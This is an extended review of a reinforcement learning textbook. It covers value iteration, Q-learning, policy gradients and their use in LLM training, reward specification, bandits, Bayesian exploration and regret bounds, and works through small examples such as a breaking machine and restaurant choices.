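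Value iteration converges because each round shrinks the distance between any two sets of value estimates to at most $\gamma$ times what it was, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the initial estimates are all zero, the error after $n$ rounds is at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 therefore takes 66 rounds when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 917 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

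Policy iteration works on whole policies instead. Suppose the owner starts by always idling, which is worth 6 in the working state and 5.4 in the broken one. In the working state, running once and then idling would be worth $1+0.45\times(6+5.4)=6.13$, so the owner switches to running. Solving two linear equations shows that always running is worth 6.90 in the working state and 6.21 in the broken one. Idling once before running would be worth only 6.81, so policy iteration stops after two exact evaluations. Each evaluation takes more computation than a round of value iteration, and can take a lot when there are many states. Modified policy iteration reduces this work by evaluating each policy only roughly before improving it.

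### Learning from samples

Both methods use the 50% chance of a breakdown. An owner who doesn't know that figure can still run the machine and see what happens. Q-learning, the best-known algorithm in chapter 7, keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, the agent updates it:

$$q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')\big].$$

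The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. (The open version leaves out $\gamma$ here and puts the update before the agent has seen $s'$. A more general algorithm two pages later gets both right.)

If the estimates are already correct, the term in square brackets is 7.21 when the machine survives a run and 6.59 when it breaks. The average of the two is 6.90, the true value of running. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) expresses this by writing each update as an exact step of value iteration plus noise that averages zero.

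Two standard conditions on the step sizes ensure that the noise dies out without stopping the learning too soon:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t=\infty,\qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2<\infty.$$

The step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the estimate can move any distance from a bad initial guess, and their squares must have a finite sum, which keeps the accumulated noise finite. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, for example by choosing a random action a small fraction of the time. These requirements are linked because the step size for a state and action advances to its next value only when the agent tries that action in that state.

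Dimitrakakis and Ortner illustrate the conditions by estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. With steps of $t^{-3/2}$, the first sum is finite, and the first observation permanently keeps about 18% of the weight. With steps of $1/\sqrt{t}$, the second sum is infinite, and they describe the estimate as oscillating. The oscillations still shrink in this example, so the conditions are sufficient, as they say, but not necessary. The typical error after 1,000 observations is about 0.13, compared with 0.03 for steps of $1/t$.

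The two step-size conditions also don't guarantee fast convergence. In a numerical example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), step sizes of $1/n$ satisfy both conditions but leave an error of 1.71 after 20,000 steps. A constant step size of 0.05 violates the second condition, and its error never falls below a certain level, yet it reaches 0.17. Step sizes of $1/n^{0.7}$ satisfy both conditions and reach 0.045. When Q-learning runs for a limited time, these differences matter more than whether it eventually converges.

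Q-learning can also solve stopping problems like those in chapter 5. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* (2025) uses it to detect a change as quickly as possible when the agent cannot observe the true state directly.

### Too many states for a table

A table of estimates works for a machine with two states, but not for a pendulum, whose angle and speed can take any value. In chapter 8, Dimitrakakis and Ortner replace the table with a weighted sum of features, $v_\theta(s)=\sum_i\theta_i f_i(s)$. For the pendulum, the features are a 16 by 16 grid of smooth bumps, so the agent learns 256 weights. It can then estimate the value of states it has never visited, but there may be no weights that reproduce the true value function.

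Small errors in value estimates can cause large losses. If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, a policy that acts on the estimates loses at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $18\epsilon$ when $\gamma=0.9$. In the machine example, errors below 0.099 cause no loss, because running still looks better than idling. But if the owner overestimates the value of the working state by 0.1 and underestimates that of the broken state by 0.1, idling looks better, and the owner loses 0.90. Approximate policy iteration repeats the approximation in every round, so its bound is ten times as large when $\gamma=0.9$, even if the agent improves each policy perfectly.

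Q-learning also loses its general guarantee of convergence. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026), which seems to be a 2008 conference paper posted much later, proves convergence for weighted sums of features only under extra conditions. One condition is that the agent gathers data with a fixed policy that gives every action a positive probability. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) cites a more recent result showing that Q-learning with such sums converges to a bounded set. The estimates therefore can't grow without limit, but they may still end up inaccurate.

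Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Let $p$ be the probability that the owner runs a working machine. Its value is then

$$\frac{0.6+0.4p}{0.1+0.045p},$$

which rises from 6 at $p=0$ to 6.90 at $p=1$. An owner who starts at $p=0.5$ and keeps moving uphill will end up always running. In general, the slope is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\,U=\sum_s x(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a),$$

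where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $x(s)$ for the discounted number of visits to state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ and then following the policy. At $p=0.5$ the working state gets 8.16 discounted visits and running is worth 0.106 more than idling, so the slope is about 0.87.

The slope is also the average, over complete runs, of each run's total reward times the gradient of its log-probability. An agent can estimate this average from its own experience, without a model or a value function, although the estimates can be very noisy. The guarantee is weaker than for policy iteration, because even with suitable steps the method only approaches a point where no small change helps, which may be far from the best policy.

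### Reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

The book covers policy gradients in only four pages, but they are now the part of chapters 5 to 8 closest to how developers train large language models. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains the correspondence. The policy is the language model, the actions are the tokens (pieces of words) it produces, and the reward is a score for the whole answer. Within a single answer, the transitions are known exactly, because choosing a token adds it to the text, but the number of possible texts makes the problem difficult.

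Developers first trained a separate model on people's preferences between answers and used its scores as rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), they have since shifted towards rewards based on what a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

The methods have changed too. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the default, is a policy gradient method. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as clipping updates to prevent large, destabilising changes. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the value function, but group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer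 out of four is right, it scores 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four are right or all four wrong, every reward equals the average, so the comparison provides no training signal.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) estimates that GRPO needs about 60% of the memory PPO does. It also notes that the methods of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI are not public, so any comparison with the book has to rely on open work.

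Much of this resembles material in chapter 8. Dimitrakakis and Ortner suggest subtracting the value of the state when estimating the gradient, and GRPO's group average serves the same purpose. They also show how to learn from data collected under an older policy by weighting each run by how much more or less likely it is under the new policy. The weight is a product of one factor per action, so it can become extreme over a long answer. PPO's clipping limits the effect of such weights, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a variant with a single weight for the whole answer, which the paper describes as more stable. The chapter does not cover clipping or the practical problems of training large neural networks.

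Language models that use tools are closer to the book's original problem, since the environment responds to their actions. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), the agent may exchange dozens of actions and observations with its environment before it gets any reward, which makes it much harder to tell which action led to the reward. Value functions were designed for this difficulty, so the chapters on them may be less dated than the success of GRPO makes them seem.

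### Is total reward the goal?

In chapter 6, Dimitrakakis and Ortner define an agent's utility as the discounted sum of its rewards. They call this the same expected utility framework as before, except that the rewards now come in a sequence. That exception is a substantial assumption, because utility in chapter 2 measures what somebody already wants, whereas a reward is a number that a designer attaches to an event so that an agent will pursue it.

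*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, can be expressed through rewards for separate steps. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give each history a utility, but that utility need not be a sum of such rewards. For it to be one, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which requires that putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that does not depend on the histories. The utility of a history $h$ preceded by $t$ is then $r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$. The book makes the stronger assumption that the discount factor is the same for every step.

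A simple preference can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent paints two rooms red or blue, one after the other, and its owner only wants them to be different colours. If each room earns a reward that depends only on its own colour, the total rewards for red-blue and blue-red have the same sum as those for red-red and blue-blue. The two combinations with different colours therefore cannot both earn more than the two with matching colours. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses a general result of this kind, that some sets of acceptable policies cannot be singled out by any reward based only on the latest experience. The owner can avoid the problem by including the first room's colour in the state.

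Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. An agent that dislikes variance enough will choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. No policy that ignores the first reward can do this. The gambler in chapter 2, whose utility rises more slowly as winnings grow, has the same problem because the value of the next win depends on the winnings so far. The remedy is again a larger state, one that includes the running total, but this makes every algorithm in these chapters slower.

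Enlarging the state is not enough to express some goals. For instance, a limit on average energy use can violate the independence axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single number cannot represent goals that nobody can compare. This is much the same as the objection to assumption SP1 in chapter 2.

Even when a suitable reward exists, the designer may fail to specify it. Suppose that each repair of the machine should subtract 0.5 from the reward, but the designer forgets to include this penalty. Always running is then worth 5.34, less than the 6 from always idling, but value iteration will still select running. Idling is the better choice for any repair penalty above 0.29. More computation would not help, because the algorithm has correctly solved the problem as stated.

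One of the book's mazes has a similar problem. The agent loses 1 point per step and 100 points if it falls into a pit, which ends the walk. It also sometimes moves in a random direction. When the moves are random enough, the best policy from some squares is to jump into the pit rather than avoid it and lose 1 point per step forever. A designer who wanted the agent to avoid the pit would need a different penalty.

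The same problem arises with language models. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when GRPO uses a single score, it always encourages the higher-scoring of two answers in a group more, however much worse that answer is in ways the score leaves out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the designer's reward as a flawed first attempt and corrects it using preferences between pairs of complete runs. Its experiments used simulated preferences, so they do not show how well the method works with real human judgements.

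## Learning an unknown environment while acting in it

An agent that uses Q-learning in a small MDP will eventually find the best policy, but there is almost no guarantee on how much reward it loses while learning. Dimitrakakis and Ortner discuss these losses in chapters 9 and 10, after introducing the simplest case in chapter 6.

That case is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The options are called arms, after the levers of slot machines. In the book's example, patients arrive one at a time and a doctor chooses one of several untested treatments for each. The doctor may want to heal as many of these patients as possible or to find the best treatment for later ones. These goals call for different policies, and the rest of this section is about the first goal.

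### Belief as part of the state

If every treatment either works or fails and the doctor has a Beta prior for each, the doctor's belief depends only on how often each one has worked and failed. The doctor can therefore work out in advance which beliefs might come next, and how likely each is. That is all an MDP requires, so the belief can serve as the state. Learning then becomes planning in a larger but fully known MDP, and backwards induction solves it:

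$$U^*(\xi)=\max_a\Big\{\mathbb{E}[r\mid\xi,a]+\sum_{\xi'}P(\xi'\mid\xi,a)\,U^*(\xi')\Big\}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the current belief and $\xi'$ the belief after seeing the reward $r$.

Suppose that a dinner at Les Epinards is good with probability 0.55, and that the traveller has a uniform prior over the same probability for King's Arm. For a single dinner Les Epinards is better, at 0.55 against 0.50. For two dinners, starting at King's Arm is worth

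$$0.5+0.5\times\tfrac23+0.5\times 0.55\approx 1.108,$$

while two dinners at Les Epinards are worth 1.100. A good first dinner raises the estimate for King's Arm to 2/3, so the traveller returns. A bad one lowers it to 1/3, so the traveller switches. Trying King's Arm costs 0.05 on the first evening and gains 0.058 on the second.

Over seven dinners the advantage grows to 4.21 good meals against 3.85. The best policy gives up on King's Arm if the first dinner there is bad. If the first is good and the second bad, the traveller should go a third time, even though the estimate is back at 0.50, because five dinners remain to use what they learn. The calculation already includes the value of information, so it needs no separate bonus for exploring.

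The same construction works for any unknown MDP. Each new state pairs the original state with a belief about the environment, and Dimitrakakis and Ortner call the result a belief-augmented MDP.

Its size makes exact planning difficult. With two untried restaurants and 20 dinners, there are $4^{20}$ possible histories, about a trillion. Many histories lead to the same belief, so only 1,771 beliefs are possible after the last dinner, but with ten untried restaurants that number rises to 69 billion. In an MDP with ten states and five actions, a belief can involve 500 separate transition counts. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes exact planning as intractable for anything beyond the simplest toy problems.

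### Planning with less than the whole tree

The expected-MDP heuristic averages all the possible environments, weighted by belief, and solves the result as if it were the true environment. The agent keeps updating its belief and solves the new average from time to time. In the restaurant problem, the average for King's Arm is 0.50, so the traveller eats at Les Epinards all week and never explores.

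The average environment can also be one that the agent knows to be impossible. Dimitrakakis and Ortner give a counterexample of this kind. A simpler one has two bridges in a row on the only road to a prize of 1. The agent knows that exactly one bridge is down, but not which one, so it can't reach the prize. In the average environment, however, each bridge holds independently with probability 1/2, so trying for the prize has an expected value of 0.25. An agent that plans in the average environment would therefore turn down a certain reward of 0.2 to try for the prize.

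Planning for the most likely environment avoids using an average that could not be the true environment, but it can still lead to bad choices. If a prize of 1 is equally likely to be behind any of 20 doors, the heuristic opens a door, for an expected reward of 0.05, even when a certain reward of 0.1 is available.

Upper and lower bounds let the agent search the tree of beliefs without exploring all of it. Any policy gives a lower bound on the best achievable value, and an agent told the true environment at the start would achieve the upper bound:

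$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}\;\le\;V^*_{\xi}\;\le\;\int V^*_{\mu}\,d\xi(\mu).$$

The true value of the week of dinners is 4.21, which lies between the 3.85 from eating only at Les Epinards and the 4.56 from having perfect knowledge of King's Arm. If the first dinner at King's Arm is bad, eating the remaining six at Les Epinards is worth 3.30. Any plan that starts with a second visit to King's Arm is then worth at most 3.24, even if the traveller learns the restaurant's exact quality straight afterwards. The traveller can therefore discard all such plans without evaluating each one.

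Thompson sampling takes much less computation. The agent draws one environment at random from its belief and acts as if it were the true one, then updates the belief and draws again. The traveller would try King's Arm first with probability 45%, the chance that it is better than Les Epinards. The probability of returning would be 70% after one good dinner there and 20% after one bad dinner. In an MDP the agent keeps the same draw for a while, because a plan may take many steps to produce a reward.

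The method ignores how much time is left, so the traveller would be as likely to visit an untried King's Arm on the last evening as on the first. A possible improvement is to draw several environments and choose one policy that does well across them. In the book's test on a small chain of states, regret fell as the number of draws rose.

### When the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only clues about the current state. Suppose the owner of the machine that breaks in half of its runs cannot look inside it, but has a warning light that is right 80% of the time. After a run, the probability that the machine is broken is 50%, and it rises to 80% if the light comes on. If the owner knows all these probabilities, the belief about the machine's condition can again serve as the state.

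An unknown MDP is thus a special POMDP, in which the hidden thing is the environment itself and never changes. POMDPs are hard even when all the probabilities are known, and harder when they are not. (The open version says that with just two candidate models there is no finite way to write down the belief. With finitely many hidden states there is: one probability for each pair of model and current state. The difficulty arises when the transition probabilities could take any value.)

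### Optimism instead of a prior

Chapter 10 drops the prior and measures an algorithm by its regret. For a bandit problem with $T$ rounds, this is $T$ times the best arm's average reward, minus the agent's expected total reward. Always choosing the arm with the best average so far can fail badly, because an excellent arm that starts with a few bad results may never be chosen again.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can mislead. If $\bar x_n$ is the average of $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1, and $\mu$ is their true mean, then

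$$P(\mu-\bar x_n\ge\epsilon)\le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $t^{-4}$, which shrinks quickly with the round number $t$, and solving for $\epsilon$ gives $\epsilon=\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$. The UCB1 algorithm adds this margin to each arm's average and chooses the arm with the highest total:

$$\bar x_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}.$$

Suppose that after 100 pulls one arm has averaged 0.6 over 80 pulls and another 0.5 over 20. Adding UCB1's exploration bonuses gives $0.6+0.34=0.94$ and $0.5+0.68=1.18$, so UCB1 chooses the arm with the lower average. If neither average changed, it would choose that arm 29 times in a row. Thompson sampling with uniform priors and rewards of 0 or 1 would choose that arm only about 20% of the time at first.

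Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between arm $i$'s mean and the best mean. The expected regret of UCB1 after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_i}+5\sum_i\Delta_i.$$

The proof counts how often the algorithm pulls each inferior arm $i$, since each such pull reduces the expected reward by $\Delta_i$. If every true mean is within its margin, the best arm's total is above its true mean. Once the agent has pulled arm $i$ at least $8\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ times, twice its margin is no more than $\Delta_i$, so arm $i$'s total is below the best arm's true mean and the algorithm does not pull it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the rounds in which some margin fails add fewer than four expected pulls, however long the game lasts.

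For a fixed bandit problem, no reasonable algorithm can keep its loss from growing at least logarithmically, but the constants matter. With two arms whose mean rewards differ by 0.1, the upper bound on the loss after 10,000 rounds is 737, while choosing the wrong arm every time would lose 1,000. Before about round 7,100, the bound is higher than the loss from always choosing the wrong arm.

### From arms to whole environments

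In an MDP, a bad action can also leave the agent somewhere bad. To measure how costly this can be, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the diameter, the longest average travel time between any two states when the agent takes the fastest route:

$$D=\max_{s\ne s'}\min_\pi \mathbb{E}[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi].$$

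The machine takes two steps on average to go from working to broken, and repair takes one, so the diameter is $D=2$. A finite diameter means the agent can recover from any mistake.

Their algorithm, UCRL2, repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from experience, with a margin of error for each state and action.
2. Among all the MDPs within these margins, find the one that allows the highest average reward, and the policy that achieves it.
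3. Follow that policy until the number of times the agent has tried some action in some state has doubled.

The second step is a form of value iteration in which the agent also picks the transition probabilities, shifting as much probability towards the best next state as the margins allow. The third step keeps the agent from switching plans before the current one has had time to work.

Jaksch and colleagues measure regret against the long-run average reward of the best policy. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret after $T$ steps is at most

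$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}.$$

If the true MDP is within the margins, the reward predicted by the optimistic MDP is at least as high as the best policy's actual reward. Regret is therefore at most the difference between the chosen policy's predicted and actual reward, which comes from errors in the estimates. An error in the transition probabilities adds at most about its size times the gap between the best and worst state values. That gap is at most $D$, because an agent in the worst state could reach the best one in at most $D$ steps on average, missing at most 1 in reward per step. The errors shrink as visits accumulate, and adding up their effects gives the bound.

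The loss per step therefore tends to zero, but the bound is uninformative for a long time. Until about step 1.4 million, the bound for the two-state machine with $\delta=0.05$ exceeds the regret of an agent that never earns any reward. The algorithm may do much better than its bound.

### How much better the bounds have become

Jaksch and colleagues also show that for every algorithm there is some MDP on which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. Apart from constants and logarithms, their upper bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$. According to the open version of the book, this gap has not been closed, and several attempts to close it have unresolved problems in their proofs.

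Boone and Zhang's *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) closed it, up to logarithmic factors, with a polynomial-time algorithm. They replace the diameter with the span, the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states. The span is never larger than the diameter, and for the machine it is 2/3 rather than 2. Their regret grows as $\sqrt{\text{span}\times SAT}$, and no algorithm can do better in general. They credit a 2019 algorithm with reaching this rate first, so the book's remark was arguably already out of date. But that algorithm had to know the span in advance, and nobody could run it efficiently.

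With ten states, five actions and a span of 10, Boone and Zhang's rate applies only after about $10^{64}$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, reduce this to about 500,000, or 50,000 if the agent knows the span. They also prove that not knowing the span unavoidably puts the agent at a disadvantage. Their regret bound is nearly constant when actions have predictable results, as it should be, since one try then reveals where an action leads.

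Learning is easier to analyse when the agent can sample any state and action at will, as in a simulator. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) settles how many samples the agent then needs for a given span, up to constant factors. It doesn't cover the rewards an agent loses while learning.

### A wrong prior or an implausible world

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
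| Exact Bayesian planning | A prior and a great deal of computation | Highest expected utility under that prior | Wrong prior; large problems |
| Thompson sampling | A prior and a way to solve one sampled MDP | Low regret on average over the prior | Prior that underrates the best option; short horizons |
| UCB1 and UCRL2 | Bounded rewards and, for UCRL2, a finite diameter | Low regret in every environment that meets the conditions | Short horizons; overly optimistic models |

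A misleading prior can prevent the agent from getting the data that would correct it. Suppose a scathing review leaves the traveller with a Beta(1, 19) prior for King's Arm, so they expect 5% of dinners there to be good, when in fact 90% are. The chance that a draw from this prior exceeds 0.55 is about 1 in 4 million, so with Thompson sampling the traveller would in practice never go. They would not go with exact planning over a holiday either.

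Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, quantify this for a special case. If the prior gives the true model probability $p$, regret can grow as $\sqrt{T/p}$ when $p$ is small, so lowering $p$ from 4% to 1% doubles the regret bound. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) gives a more reassuring bound for short problems. When mean rewards differ by at most 1, using the wrong prior for $H$ steps reduces total reward by at most $2H^2$ times the distance between the two priors. For a week of dinners and priors that differ by 1%, the loss is at most about one good meal.

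Optimism has the opposite weakness. If the traveller used UCB1, with no margin for Les Epinards because its quality is known, they would eat at King's Arm all week whatever the food was like. Even if every dinner there were bad, they would go back to Les Epinards only on day 22. Under the uniform prior, this policy yields 3.5 good meals a week on average, less than never trying King's Arm. UCB1 keeps trying King's Arm for so long in case the bad dinners were bad luck, which is useful over thousands of rounds, but a week is too short to benefit from it.

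UCRL2 is also too optimistic because it is optimistic about every state at once. Osband and Van Roy illustrate this with an agent that moves at random to one of many states, each with its own reward. With 100 states and 1,000 visits, each state has only about ten visits, so its margin is ten times as wide as one based on all the rewards together. Any one state could be much better than it looks, but all 100 hardly ever are at the same time. In their simulations, UCRL2's estimates became far too high as the number of states grew, while Thompson sampling's stayed stable. They also prove that Thompson sampling's regret, averaged over a correct prior, is at most about twice the regret bound for any optimistic algorithm whose bound is proved in the usual way.

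That average guarantee is weaker than UCRL2's because it allows large losses in environments that have low probability under the prior. But UCRL2's guarantee depends on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. An optimistic robot that has never stepped off a roof has reason to try it, while a Bayesian robot can avoid doing so if its designer included the danger in the prior.

Dimitrakakis and Ortner give two reasons for using distribution-free methods: people often cannot specify a prior, and the Bayesian solution is often intractable. They describe optimism as a heuristic, so they treat it as a practical substitute for Bayesian planning rather than a different account of what the agent should optimize. Earlier in the book, they mention that choosing the prior as if nature were an opponent can connect Bayesian and distribution-free methods.

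Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) developed this idea further in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, where nature chooses the prior that maximises the agent's regret. If nature could minimise utility instead, it would choose a world without rewards. Suppose one of two buttons always pays 1 and the other always pays nothing. One press reveals which is which, so only the first press can be a mistake. The worst prior gives each button a probability of 1/2 of being the one that pays, which makes the expected regret 1/2. An agent without a prior can guarantee the same expected regret by tossing a coin to choose its first press.

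They prove that the two figures match when there are finitely many possible MDPs, a finite horizon and known rewards. In their experiments, policies based on worst-case priors were more robust than policies based on uniform ones. But the worst prior differs from problem to problem, and finding it adds another hard calculation to one that was already too large.
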